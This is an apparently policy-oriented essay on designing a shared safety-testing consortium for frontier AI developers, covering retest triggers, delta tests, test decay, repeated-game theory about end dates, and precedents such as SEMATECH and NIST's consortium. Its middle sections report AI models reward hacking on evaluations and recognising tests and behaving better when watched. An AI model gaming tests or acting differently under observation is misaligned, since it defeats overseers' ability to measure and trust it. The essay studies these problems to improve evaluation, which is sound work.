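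A model's price is also a poor guide to whether it needs testing. Anthropic sells Opus as a cheaper line than Fable, so a rule that covered only the most expensive models would have skipped Opus 5.5. Yet with its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a hacking test. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, had scored 62% on the same test three weeks earlier.

A fixed calendar lets testers plan their year, but developers do not release models to the same calendar. If tests began on the first day of each quarter, GPT-5.5, released on 24 April, would have waited until 1 July, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have replaced it eight days into the test. The main benefit of a fixed calendar is that repeated tests catch dangers that grow while the model stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may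 find new methods, or better tools for getting results out of a model, even if its abilities remain constant.

The members could also agree to retest a model when it crosses a capability threshold, such as breaking into the imitation network in half its attempts. This is partly circular, since someone has to test the model to learn that it has crossed the threshold. Thresholds work better for deciding how thoroughly to test a model once a cheaper test has given a worrying result.

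Existing laws and company policies offer founders limited help with the wording. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will handle catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

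California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but the developer's own framework defines what counts as substantial. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company with a vague definition therefore runs less legal risk than one with a precise definition, when the reverse would be better.

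The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, commits signatories to updating their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They must update sooner if they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Any of the three companies above would have made about six releases in six months.

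Companies have set more precise triggers in the past. OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute, the computing power behind a model adjusted for better training methods, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents, but the old rules are still useful examples because an outsider with the developer's figures could have checked whether they were followed.

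### Small updates that add up

A rule that compares each version only with the one before it can miss large changes that build up gradually, even if everyone follows it. Suppose members retest in full when a model's success rate on the imitation network rises by ten percentage points from one version to the next. A model that starts at 15% and gains four points with each update would reach 39% after six updates without triggering a full retest.

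The remedy is to compare each new version with the last fully tested one. In the example, the third update reaches 27%, twelve points above the starting version, and triggers a new test.

This comparison also needs far fewer test runs to be reliable. Distinguishing a 15% success rate from a 19% one takes about 1,400 runs of each version, if the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Distinguishing 15% from 27% takes about 180 runs of each. If a consortium compares only neighbouring versions, most of the differences it finds will be noise.

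Safeguards can drift too. A developer may loosen a filter repeatedly to cut false alarms, each time with good reason and after checking that the filter still blocks nearly everything it blocked the month before. After a year, nobody knows how the filter compares with the one outside evaluators approved. Anthropic's rule of six months of accumulated fine-tuning was a rough answer to the same problem in training. The rule was based on calendar time because the company had no better way to measure the combined effect of many small improvements.

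### What goes into a delta test

Delta tests make frequent updates affordable, but they are only as good as the guess about what changed. A workable procedure might run like this:

1. The developer tells the tester what it changed: the model itself, its safeguards, its tools, or its default settings.
2. The tester runs a fixed core of automated tests, the same for every update, with the same number of attempts.
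3. The tester adds tests that match the declared change. For the September image fix, these would include harmful requests hidden in pictures. For a change to biology safeguards, they would include dangerous questions, harmless ones and known jailbreaks.
4. The tester draws a few more tests at random from everything else.
5. If any result differs from the last full test by more than an agreed margin, the model gets a new full test.

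The random draw guards against side effects the developer did not expect. Suppose the full test has 40 areas, the developer declares that an update affects 8 of them, and the tester adds 8 of the other 32 at random. If the update has damaged one of the other 32, the chance that the tester checks it is only 25%. But if the fault persists and the tester draws afresh after each update, the chance of checking the damaged area at least once in four updates is 68%.

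The testing tools also change. Testers now use AI models to grade most answers, and those models come from the same companies as the models being tested and are replaced just as often. If a tester upgrades its grader in the week a new model comes out, a change in the score could be due to either. So the tester should keep the old grader, or regrade old transcripts with the new one and compare the scores. It should also use graders from more than one developer. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari), an account of an Anthropic paper published on 13 November, lists a preference for models from the same company among the weaknesses of AI graders.

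Outside users cannot set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and Google has begun withdrawing the same control. Testers who held temperature constant to compare versions can no longer do so without special access.

### Why tests wear out

Even a test that runs on time loses value with use, partly because questions leak. The paper that Kumari describes recommends new and varied test data to counter this. It also warns about reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a passing score without showing the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Predictable questions make reward hacking easier, as do answers left in the test environment.

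Reward hacking rates vary widely between current models. Gray Swan, a testing startup, found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. If models cheat on a safety test as often as they did in these scenarios, testers will have to read transcripts as well as scores.

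Scores also saturate, getting so close to the top or bottom of the scale that they no longer distinguish between models. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, in which models try to rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78% in September and Mythos 5.2 scored 90% about eleven weeks later. Another rise of that size would exceed 100%. This is a serious problem when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that fails most of a test probably lacks the ability, but one that passes nearly all of it might be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can measure.

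The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Testers would need nearly 6,000 runs of each model to tell GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% from a future model's 0.4%.

The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned it might be being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Newer models may recognise tests without mentioning it, and METR had this uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol. New questions do not solve the problem if they still look like test questions. Tests built from records of real use are harder to recognise, but outside evaluators need access inside a company to build them.

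### How a consortium renews its tests

Replacing used test questions takes a lot of work for one developer and less when several share it, because the same question can be used on each developer's model. A developer can see what testers ask its own model, but its rivals cannot, so the question is still new to them.

Suppose each full test needs 80 new tasks and the consortium runs one for every top-of-range release. Based on the 2026 table, that means five tests for OpenAI, six for Anthropic and three for Google. If each company had a separate tester, the testers would have to write 1,120 tasks in total. A shared tester could write 480 for Anthropic's six tests and reuse them for the other two companies. It could not reuse them if members shared transcripts, so rules about what members may see of each other's tests affect the number of tasks needed as well as secrecy.

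The tester should keep some old tasks in every new set, because otherwise a lower score caused by harder tasks would make a model look safer. If a model scores 60% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, the new tasks are harder, and the tester can use that difference to compare this year's scores with last year's.

If a member's model does much better on public practice questions than on secret ones of similar difficulty, the practice questions have probably leaked into its training. The tester should then ignore the practice score and replace those questions.

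Interactive tests, in which an AI model plays the user, as Anthropic's auditing agent did in 2025, stay useful longer than fixed lists of prompts. They give the tested model less to memorise, although it can still become familiar with the scenarios. The paper Kumari describes recommends interactive tests in which a model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is a shared test that covers several developers' latest models and follows 17 indicators. The company says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. It has also introduced 12 new safety tests built with Nvidia. Developers are a good source of new tests because they know how their models fail. But Nvidia's own models appear in the tracker, so Nvidia would have an advantage on any of those 12 tests. A consortium can avoid this problem by running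 each member's tests only on other members' models.

### What frequent updates require of the consortium

Negotiating each test separately would use up much of the time available for it. If lawyers take two weeks to agree the terms for a new model and the test takes three, coverage at seven-week intervals falls from 57% to 29%. At four-week intervals it is zero. Members therefore need to settle the terms once, in a founding agreement, and let rules decide what happens at each release. Under such rules:

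- A member gives notice of every change to a model or its safeguards, and says which kind of change it is.
- The tester can decide that a change is larger than the member says. The member may appeal, but testing continues in the meantime.
- Each kind of change has its own deadline for access and for results.
- The members review the rules once or twice a year, and not in the week of a contested release.

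Testers need standing access that goes beyond what customers get. Anthropic routes many of the biology and cybersecurity questions sent to Fable 5.2 to its weaker Opus models, so a tester with an ordinary account might be scoring Opus. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review, which could interrupt a test. Testers need to see the model both with and without such safeguards, because the public uses the model with them, but someone who stole it would have the version without them.

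Testers also need access to old versions. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October. According to Releasebot, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks later. After that, nobody outside Google can rerun a disputed test on Argon or use it as the baseline for a delta test. Members could promise to keep each fully tested version available to the tester for, say, two years.

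Testers should also keep their access when a developer suspends public access to a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored it on 1 July. A tester with only a customer's access would have lost nineteen days of testing.

The workload is also too steady to justify assembling a new team for each project. A three-week test for each of the 33 release dates would have taken 99 team-weeks over a 44-week period, enough work for more than two full-time teams. Full tests for the 14 top-of-range releases and one-week delta tests for the other 19 would have taken 61 team-weeks, or about one and a half teams. But September alone had seven release dates, so a consortium staffed only for the average would fall behind whenever releases bunched.

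Permanent staff also know how each developer's models behaved in the last test, which helps them identify what has changed. Members would still have to decide how to split the cost, and charging per version would give them a reason to report fewer versions. Regular releases do help cooperation, because a member that cheats on one test must face the same partners at the next. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

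## What theory says about setting an end date

An end date creates a last round, and members can't punish cheating in that round by retaliating in the next. How much this should worry a testing consortium depends on how many rounds it has, how well its members can see what the others are doing, and whether they would gain from cheating.

### Two developers and a stream of releases

Suppose two developers exchange tests whenever both have a new model out. In each round, a developer either tests and shares fully or holds back, for example by giving its rival's model a cursory look, keeping its best tests to itself, or leaving a bad result out of its report. The scores below are invented and stand for everything the developer cares about, including staff time, trade secrets and a safer product.

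| Developer's score | Partner tests and shares fully | Partner holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tests and shares fully | 3 | 0 |
| Developer holds back | 5 | 1 |

A developer scores more by holding back, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner holds back. If both reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers meet only once, both hold back.

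Now suppose that after each round, another follows with probability *p*, the continuation probability. Suppose also that each developer tests and shares fully until the partner holds back once, then holds back for good. Would either developer gain by holding back first?

1. If both developers keep cooperating, each expects 3 now, 3*p* from the next round, 3*p*² from the one after, and so on. The total is 3/(1 − *p*).
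2. A developer that holds back now gets 5, then 1 in every later round. Its total is 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).
3. Cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because, once both developers hold back, neither gains by cooperating alone. For the same reason, holding back for ever is always a possible outcome, however high *p* is.

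The 0 does not appear in the formula, but it matters to a developer that is unsure of its partner. Suppose the partner will either follow the harsh rule or hold back from the start. At *p* = 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile only if the developer is certain that its partner will follow the harsh rule. At *p* = 0.6, the developer needs to think this is at least 50% likely, and at *p* = 0.75, at least 20%.

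### Why a known last round causes trouble

At the 2026 pace of about one release every four weeks, a one-year venture would have 13 rounds. If the developers test only each other's top models, it would have about six rounds for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps three for Google.

In an arrangement with 13 rounds, both developers hold back in round 13 because there is no future cooperation to protect. They also hold back in round 12, because both know that round 13 will go badly whatever they do, so neither can reward or punish the other. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each developer ends up with 13 points instead of the 39 that full cooperation would have brought.

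An open-ended venture does not have this problem, and its *p* is well above the 0.5 threshold. If the members think it has an 80% chance of surviving any given year, *p* is about 0.98 with 13 rounds a year and 0.96 with six.

Backward induction requires both developers to know when the last round is, and to know that the other knows. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, gave each of two players a number of rounds, one correct and the other five too low. Both knew the game would end, but they did not share knowledge of when, so cooperation up to the second-last round became a possible equilibrium. A consortium that ends when a project is finished has a similarly uncertain last round if its members disagree about when that will be.

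### What happened in the laboratory

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games with known and random endings. In the experiment, 390 UCLA undergraduates played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner for each game. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted a fixed two or four rounds, matching the expected length of the dice games. Both halves also included single-round games.

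In the dice sessions, players cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% when the chance of another round was 1/2, and 38% when it was 3/4. In games expected to last four rounds, 46% cooperated in the first round if the ending was random and 35% if it was fixed. By the fourth round, cooperation was 35% with a random ending and 11% with a fixed one.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula above gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, cooperation should be possible only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. But even at a continuation probability of 3/4, well above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, let each subject play between 23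 and 77 games, and found that cooperation dwindled with experience wherever theory ruled it out.

The ending made less difference in an experiment with longer games. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, put 80 students into fixed pairs, ten pairs to a group, and had every pair play at least 22 rounds. These are the cooperation rates over the first 22:

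| What the players knew about the ending | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- |
| The game lasts exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% |
| After round 22, a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60.0% |
| After round 22, a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the ending doesn't matter, because pairs varied widely. One cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one, and with ten pairs per group, that variation could hide a fairly large effect. The near-identical results for 1/6 and 5/6 are harder to explain away, since the threshold for these payoffs, 0.31, lies between them. The known ending produced a significant drop in cooperation in the last three rounds. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011)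 also found significantly more cooperation in longer games. They suggested that people may need to play the whole game several times before backward induction has much effect.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave people that practice. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games in a row, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. The "easy" payoffs offered a smaller gain from cheating and a smaller loss from being cheated than the "hard" ones. The table shows how often players cooperated from the sixteenth game on.

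| Payoffs | Rounds | First round | Last round | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 4 | 19.5% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Hard | 8 | 57.1% | 4.0% | 33.2% |
| Easy | 4 | 45.2% | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| Easy | 8 | 88.2% | 3.0% | 55.2% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round, as theory predicts, but most players did cooperate at first. They learned to cooperate until a round they had picked in advance, or until their partner cheated. In the easy eight-round games, the most common breaking point moved one round earlier for every ten games played, a slow form of backward induction. In a simulation of 1,000 games, first-round cooperation was still above 80%.

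They also calculated how sure a player must be that its partner will cooperate until someone cheats for doing the same to be worthwhile. With the scores in the developers' game, this threshold is 1/(2*H* − 3) for a venture of *H* rounds. That is 4% for 13 rounds, 11% for six, 33% for three, and 100% for two. In the experiment, the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game had the same threshold, about 41%, and players began them with similar levels of cooperation. So a longer venture helps because there is more to gain from cooperating, and a two-round trial is close to the worst length a founder could choose.

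If developers behaved like these students, a one-year venture with 13 rounds would work until roughly its last three rounds, or twelve weeks. I trust the pattern of cooperation breaking down near the end more than the exact timing. Developers have lawyers and strategists who may anticipate the end sooner, and consortia usually have more than two members. Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that cooperation falls as the number of players rises. However, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) found that a fixed ending sustained cooperation better than a random one when people played in almost continuous time and could react to each other at once. Developers who watched each other's testing day by day would be closer to that setting than to one with 13 separate rounds.

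### When partners cannot see who held back

All the calculations so far assume that a developer knows whether its partner held back, but in testing it usually doesn't. If a rival's red team finds no problems, the model may be sound, or the team may not have tried.

Suppose every release contains one flaw that becomes public within weeks if testing misses it. At the miss rates used earlier, a flaw becomes public after 9% of releases if both developers test properly, and after 30% if one of them only pretends to. If the developers stop cooperating for good the first time this happens, the threshold becomes

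*p* ≥ 1/(1 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.09) = 0.89

instead of 0.5. Worse, honest partners would fall out after eleven releases on average, which is less than a year.

A milder penalty does better. A developer gains 2 points by holding back, but this raises the chance of the penalty by 21 percentage points. To deter this, the penalty must take away at least 2/0.21 = 9.5 points, and suspending the exchange for about eight releases would be enough. But honest partners also suffer the penalty after 9% of releases, which lowers their average score by 0.86 points a round, from 3 to 2.14.

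More frequent rounds can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on how well partners observe each other. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate (meaning partners care more about the future), shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. If partners observe each other perfectly, these changes are equivalent, and all of them help by bringing retaliation closer. If partners observe each other imperfectly, a lower interest rate still always helps, but shorter periods and faster reporting always make cooperation harder when the interest rate is small.

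The example shows how slower reporting can help. Suppose the partners learn the results of two releases together, and impose the penalty only if a flaw became public after both. They then impose it 0.81% of the time if both are honest, and 2.7% of the time if one holds back on one release. The penalty has to be about 106 points because it is imposed so rarely. But honest partners lose an average of only 0.86 points for every two releases, so their average score rises to 2.57. If the first result came out early and was clean, a partner would know that no penalty could follow and could safely hold back on the second release.

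A penalty of 106 points equals the loss of about 67 releases of cooperation, or five years' worth, so only very patient partners can use it. This is why the 1991 result requires a small interest rate. It also means that partners in a one-year venture cannot threaten a penalty that severe.

Shorter periods hurt because each one supplies less evidence. Suppose the developer from earlier reports only the lowest of five scores, about 22% when the true rate is 30%, and its partner reruns the 50-attempt test once. Two honest partners' scores would typically differ by about 9 points by chance, so a gap of 8 points after one release is very weak evidence of cheating. Averaged over 13 releases, chance accounts for only about 2.5 points, so a persistent gap of 8 would be hard to explain if both partners were honest.

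This is a reason for a consortium to judge members' conduct over several releases rather than after each one, but not to delay safety warnings. A shared tester could tell every member about a dangerous new ability the same day and save its comparison of members' reporting for a review once or twice a year.

Members can also improve their evidence about who was careless. Levine and colleagues (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible outcome that is better for each than what it could secure alone, even when they see only noisy results. The central condition is that cheating by one player must affect the results differently from cheating by another. A flaw that becomes public doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't show which team was careless. Developers could meet it by planting known flaws in a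 test copy of a model, counting how many each team finds, and making the weaker team pay the stronger one. This would punish carelessness while keeping the money among the members, whereas a suspension punishes everyone.

### What an end date is good for

In the basic model, an end date can only do harm. The arguments for setting one depend on things the model leaves out, mainly that founders don't know their partners well and may find it hard to leave.

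A short venture can reveal what a partner is like, which is useful because beliefs about a partner affect cooperation. Embrey and colleagues describe a 1982 model in which players can sustain cooperation until almost the last round if there is a small chance that the other player is a committed cooperator. They also describe an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which players cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that copied its partner's previous move.

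A dishonest partner can easily pass a low-stakes trial. If the trial involves a tenth of the full stakes, the partner gains 0.2 points by cheating during it and 2 by waiting until the full stakes apply, so a patient one will wait. Such a trial will expose a partner that is disorganised, understaffed or unwilling to share anything, which may well be the more common problem, but not one that is waiting to cheat. To expose that kind of partner, the trial has to include something worth cheating over, such as an unreleased model.

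The developers who volunteer for a trial may also be the ones who least need it. In an experiment by Hauk and Nagel, reviewed by Embrey and colleagues, players could take a sure payment instead of playing a game. Those who chose to play cooperated much more than players who had no choice. But when the researchers counted the people who stayed out, overall cooperation was no higher than without the choice, and it was lower when both players had to agree to play.

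An end date also limits losses, though less than one might expect. Under the harsh rule, a developer stops cooperating after the first betrayal, so it can be a victim only once, whether the venture has 13 rounds or 130. The end date protects members when betrayal takes time to discover, or when leaving early is expensive or embarrassing. In the flaw example, a partner that never tests properly would go about three releases on average before any flaw became public. An end date also limits how much members reveal. A developer cannot take back what a rival has learned about its safeguards, but it can stop showing the rival new ones.

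The strongest argument concerns renewal. Suppose a term has *n* rounds, the members renew it with probability *r* if everyone has behaved, and they never renew it after a betrayal. Cooperation is worth 2 points a round more than going alone, so at the start of a term it is worth 2*n*/(1 − *r*) in total. In the last round before the vote, a developer gains 2 by holding back and loses the chance of that total. It therefore cooperates if

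*r* × 2*n*/(1 − *r*) ≥ 2, which means *r* ≥ 1/(*n* + 1)

For a one-year term with 13 rounds, a 7% chance of renewal is enough. With six rounds the required chance is 14%, and with one round the formula gives 0.5 again. So a renewable term can keep nearly all the incentives of an open-ended partnership, as long as members really might renew.

Noise raises the required chance of renewal. If members refuse to renew whenever a flaw from the last release becomes public, the chance of renewal after a clean result must be at least 27% with 13 rounds and 46% with six. The vote should also come several weeks after the final release, so that members have the evidence about that release when they vote.

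### Does the game describe real developers?

Developers may value safety for its own sake, or fear that a rival's accident would lead to public anger and new laws affecting them all. Suppose these concerns reduce a developer's score for holding back against a cooperative partner from 5 to 2.5, less than it would get by cooperating. A developer that expects its partner to cooperate then does best by cooperating too, even in the last round, so backward induction no longer shows that cooperation must unravel.

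The remaining problem is coordination. Each developer wants to test and share fully if the other does, but would rather hold back than be the only one doing it. In a single round, a developer should cooperate if it thinks its partner is at least 67% likely to cooperate. An end date hardly matters here. Founders would do better to focus on reassuring members that the others will cooperate, for example by having everyone hand over their test sets at the same time.

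The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic fits this picture better than the prisoner's dilemma. Neither company had promised the other a next round, yet both cooperated. But the exercise involved no unreleased models, so they had little to gain by holding back. Access to unreleased models would make holding back more tempting and might recreate the dilemma.

*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) used a repeated game to separate players who cooperate only because the game will continue from those who would cooperate anyway. According to Embrey and colleagues, the players' motives were mainly strategic, which supports the more cynical view. This may not carry over to AI developers, because the players were anonymous students with no safety mission and no colleagues who might resign in protest.

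Concern for reputation in other ventures has a similar effect to good intentions. The same companies meet in the Frontier Model Forum and in planning the Standards Authority, and governments and customers watch them, so a member that cheats in the last round of one venture could suffer for it in another. But this deters cheating only if other people find out. If they see only the noisy evidence from the flaw example, the lost reputation would have to be worth 9.5 points to deter a gain of 2, and strict confidentiality rules would weaken the deterrent further.

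The model is too optimistic in treating all rounds as alike. At *p* = 0.98, a partner that sees everything can deter a developer from holding back for a one-off gain of up to about 100 points, but only if the developer expects to need that partner afterwards. A developer whose next model will put it far ahead may expect to learn little more from its rivals. Its estimate of *p* could then fall below the threshold in the middle of an open-ended partnership, and it would hold back for the same reason as a member in the final month of a fixed term.

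## Choosing between a fixed term and a continuing partnership

If the repeated-game model is roughly right, a real chance of renewal does more for cooperation than the length of the contract. Founders also have to think about things the model leaves out, such as keeping good testers and deciding who owns the tests when a member leaves. They have five main options:

1. In a single project, members agree on a piece of work and stop when they finish it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.
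2. A fixed term ends on a set date, whatever the state of the work. Members who want to go on have to negotiate a new agreement.
3. A renewable term also ends on a set date, but the agreement says in advance who votes on extending it, and when. If they don't vote for an extension, it lapses.
4. Open-ended membership has no end date. A member leaves by giving notice, and the others carry on.
5. A standing body can run time-limited projects. The organisation keeps its staff and secure computers, while each project has its own budget and end date.

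Founders can also combine these options, as a group of American chipmakers did in the 1980s.

### SEMATECH

Japanese chipmakers greatly increased their share of the world market in the early 1980s. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded by founding SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). It worked on the machines and methods that all its members used to make chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling chips.

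*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member of Sematech paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join.

SEMATECH used three different kinds of term:

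- Membership had no end date, but a company had to give two years' notice before leaving.
- The Department of Defense matched the members' money with up to $100 million a year, and the government at first committed itself for only five years. The industry had hoped for $125 million a year for six years, as Tech Monitor reported before the launch.
- Most projects were short. About 80% of the research money supported work that was meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

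The limit on public money led to regular outside scrutiny. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH reviewed the consortium's progress in *A Report to Congress* and recommended another $100 million for 1991. As the five years ran out, supporters sought another five, which gave critics an occasion to object. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called SEMATECH's record "a warning rather than a blueprint". Congress renewed the funding in 1993.

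In July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal money, and the last appropriation came in fiscal year 1996. By then the government had paid $848 million and the members $863 million, according to the consortium's own final report, SEMATECH (1997). Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that federal support would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded. Members paid more after the subsidy ended than before, according to Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*. This is fairly good evidence that they valued the consortium, because they were free to leave.

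LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had drifted from developing better ways to make chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. The budget supports their complaint. In 1991 about $130 million of the $233 million went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

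The new direction may still have been the right one. A 1991 government survey found most members generally satisfied, and by 2003 the consortium's international successor had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign. But members who disagreed could do little except leave. If the membership agreement itself had run for a renewable term, they would have had a set date to vote on the change.

### What SEMATECH's members gained

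Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or let them do the same research at lower cost. Members' spending should rise if SEMATECH got them to pay for work that also benefits rivals, and fall if it kept them from duplicating each other's work.

They compared 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them SEMATECH members, controlling for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, and each firm's age and past spending. Relative to non-members, SEMATECH's members cut their research spending as a share of sales by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. The six members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a cut of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year. The estimated effects on investment and productivity were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

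Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the published table had swapped two sets of estimates, and that one figure, printed as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors. When they kept only integrated-circuit makers, estimates that weighted larger firms more heavily still showed a significant fall of about 1.5 points, but their other methods showed no clear effect. The saving is therefore plausible but far from certain, and no one can say how much of it came from the way SEMATECH set its terms.

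Another objection is that sharing can increase spending. Suppose a test for biological weapons knowledge costs $5 million to build, and no developer will pay for it alone. Five developers split the cost, and each spends another $1 million running the test on its own models. Each now spends $2 million instead of nothing, but knows more about its models. In another consortium, a developer might dismiss half its testers because it expects the shared team to catch any problems. Its spending falls, but its models may become less safe. Members therefore need to judge a consortium by how many tests ran and how many flaws testers found, rather than by whether they spend less.

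The consortium's own figures were no better, because SEMATECH's final report included $34.7 billion in taxes from its members as a return on the government's investment. The members would presumably have paid most of those taxes anyway. American chipmakers regained the lead in the world market in 1992, but Irwin and Klenow point to likely causes other than SEMATECH, including a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the declining importance of memory chips.

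### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Membership has no end date. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants review how each plant is run, and members promptly share reports of equipment failures and other operating experience.

A continuing partnership is especially well suited to studying rare failures. Suppose a type of valve fails dangerously about once every 50 years at each plant. A company with two plants would see a failure about once in 25 years. A group with 50 plants would see about one a year, and could then agree on a repair. If the repair did nothing, the group would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in the next year, but only a 5% chance of seeing none in the next three. It would therefore need about three years without a failure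 to be fairly confident that the repair had worked, and a two-year venture would have closed by then.

The institute is a better precedent for how long a partnership should last than for how its members should handle secrets. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they had little to lose by showing each other their methods. They also knew that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers.

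### The NIST consortium

A consortium without an end date can change its purpose instead of closing. In November 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started work in January 2024. Companies, universities and non-profits joined to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Apollo Research among the first members, and more than 280 organisations eventually took part.

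In June 2025 the government re-established the consortium's host, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and broadened its purpose to include encouraging AI adoption and promoting American technology. FedScoop described this as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

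NIST's formal notice in May described the consortium's research as "ongoing". Two months later, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that much of the work had slowed or stopped. NIST also had to restart the original consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Later in the year, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* referred to the consortium by yet another name, the NIST SI Consortium. By then it had a group working on monitoring and containing AI agents, whose members commented on new federal guidance for handling incidents during training and testing.

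The consortium survived, but it had three names in about three years. It also does less than a shared testing body would, because NIST does not use it to evaluate commercial products. Members may publicly describe their participation only in wording that NIST supplies.

The amendment was in effect a renewal on the host's timetable and terms. Developers who use a government agency or an existing industry body as a host can protect themselves with a founding agreement that requires a member vote before any change of purpose and lets members who lose the vote leave without the usual notice. The same clause would have helped SEMATECH's unhappy members.

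### Arguments for an end date

An end date forces members to review the consortium. In an open-ended consortium, a member who doubts its value has to raise the matter and may offend the others. When a fixed term is about to end, the members who want to continue have to make their case.

End dates also limit entrenchment. Staff want to keep their jobs, and a body that has achieved its aim can usually find a new one. SEMATECH acknowledged in its final report that, with American chipmakers back in the lead, it "might have declared victory and ceased operations". Its board gave it a broader set of technical problems instead. The board adopted four mission statements between 1987 and 1996, moving from giving the American industry the ability to lead the world in manufacturing to promising members "shared competitive advantage". A testing consortium that made the same shift might start keeping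 safety findings from outsiders because the findings were commercially useful.

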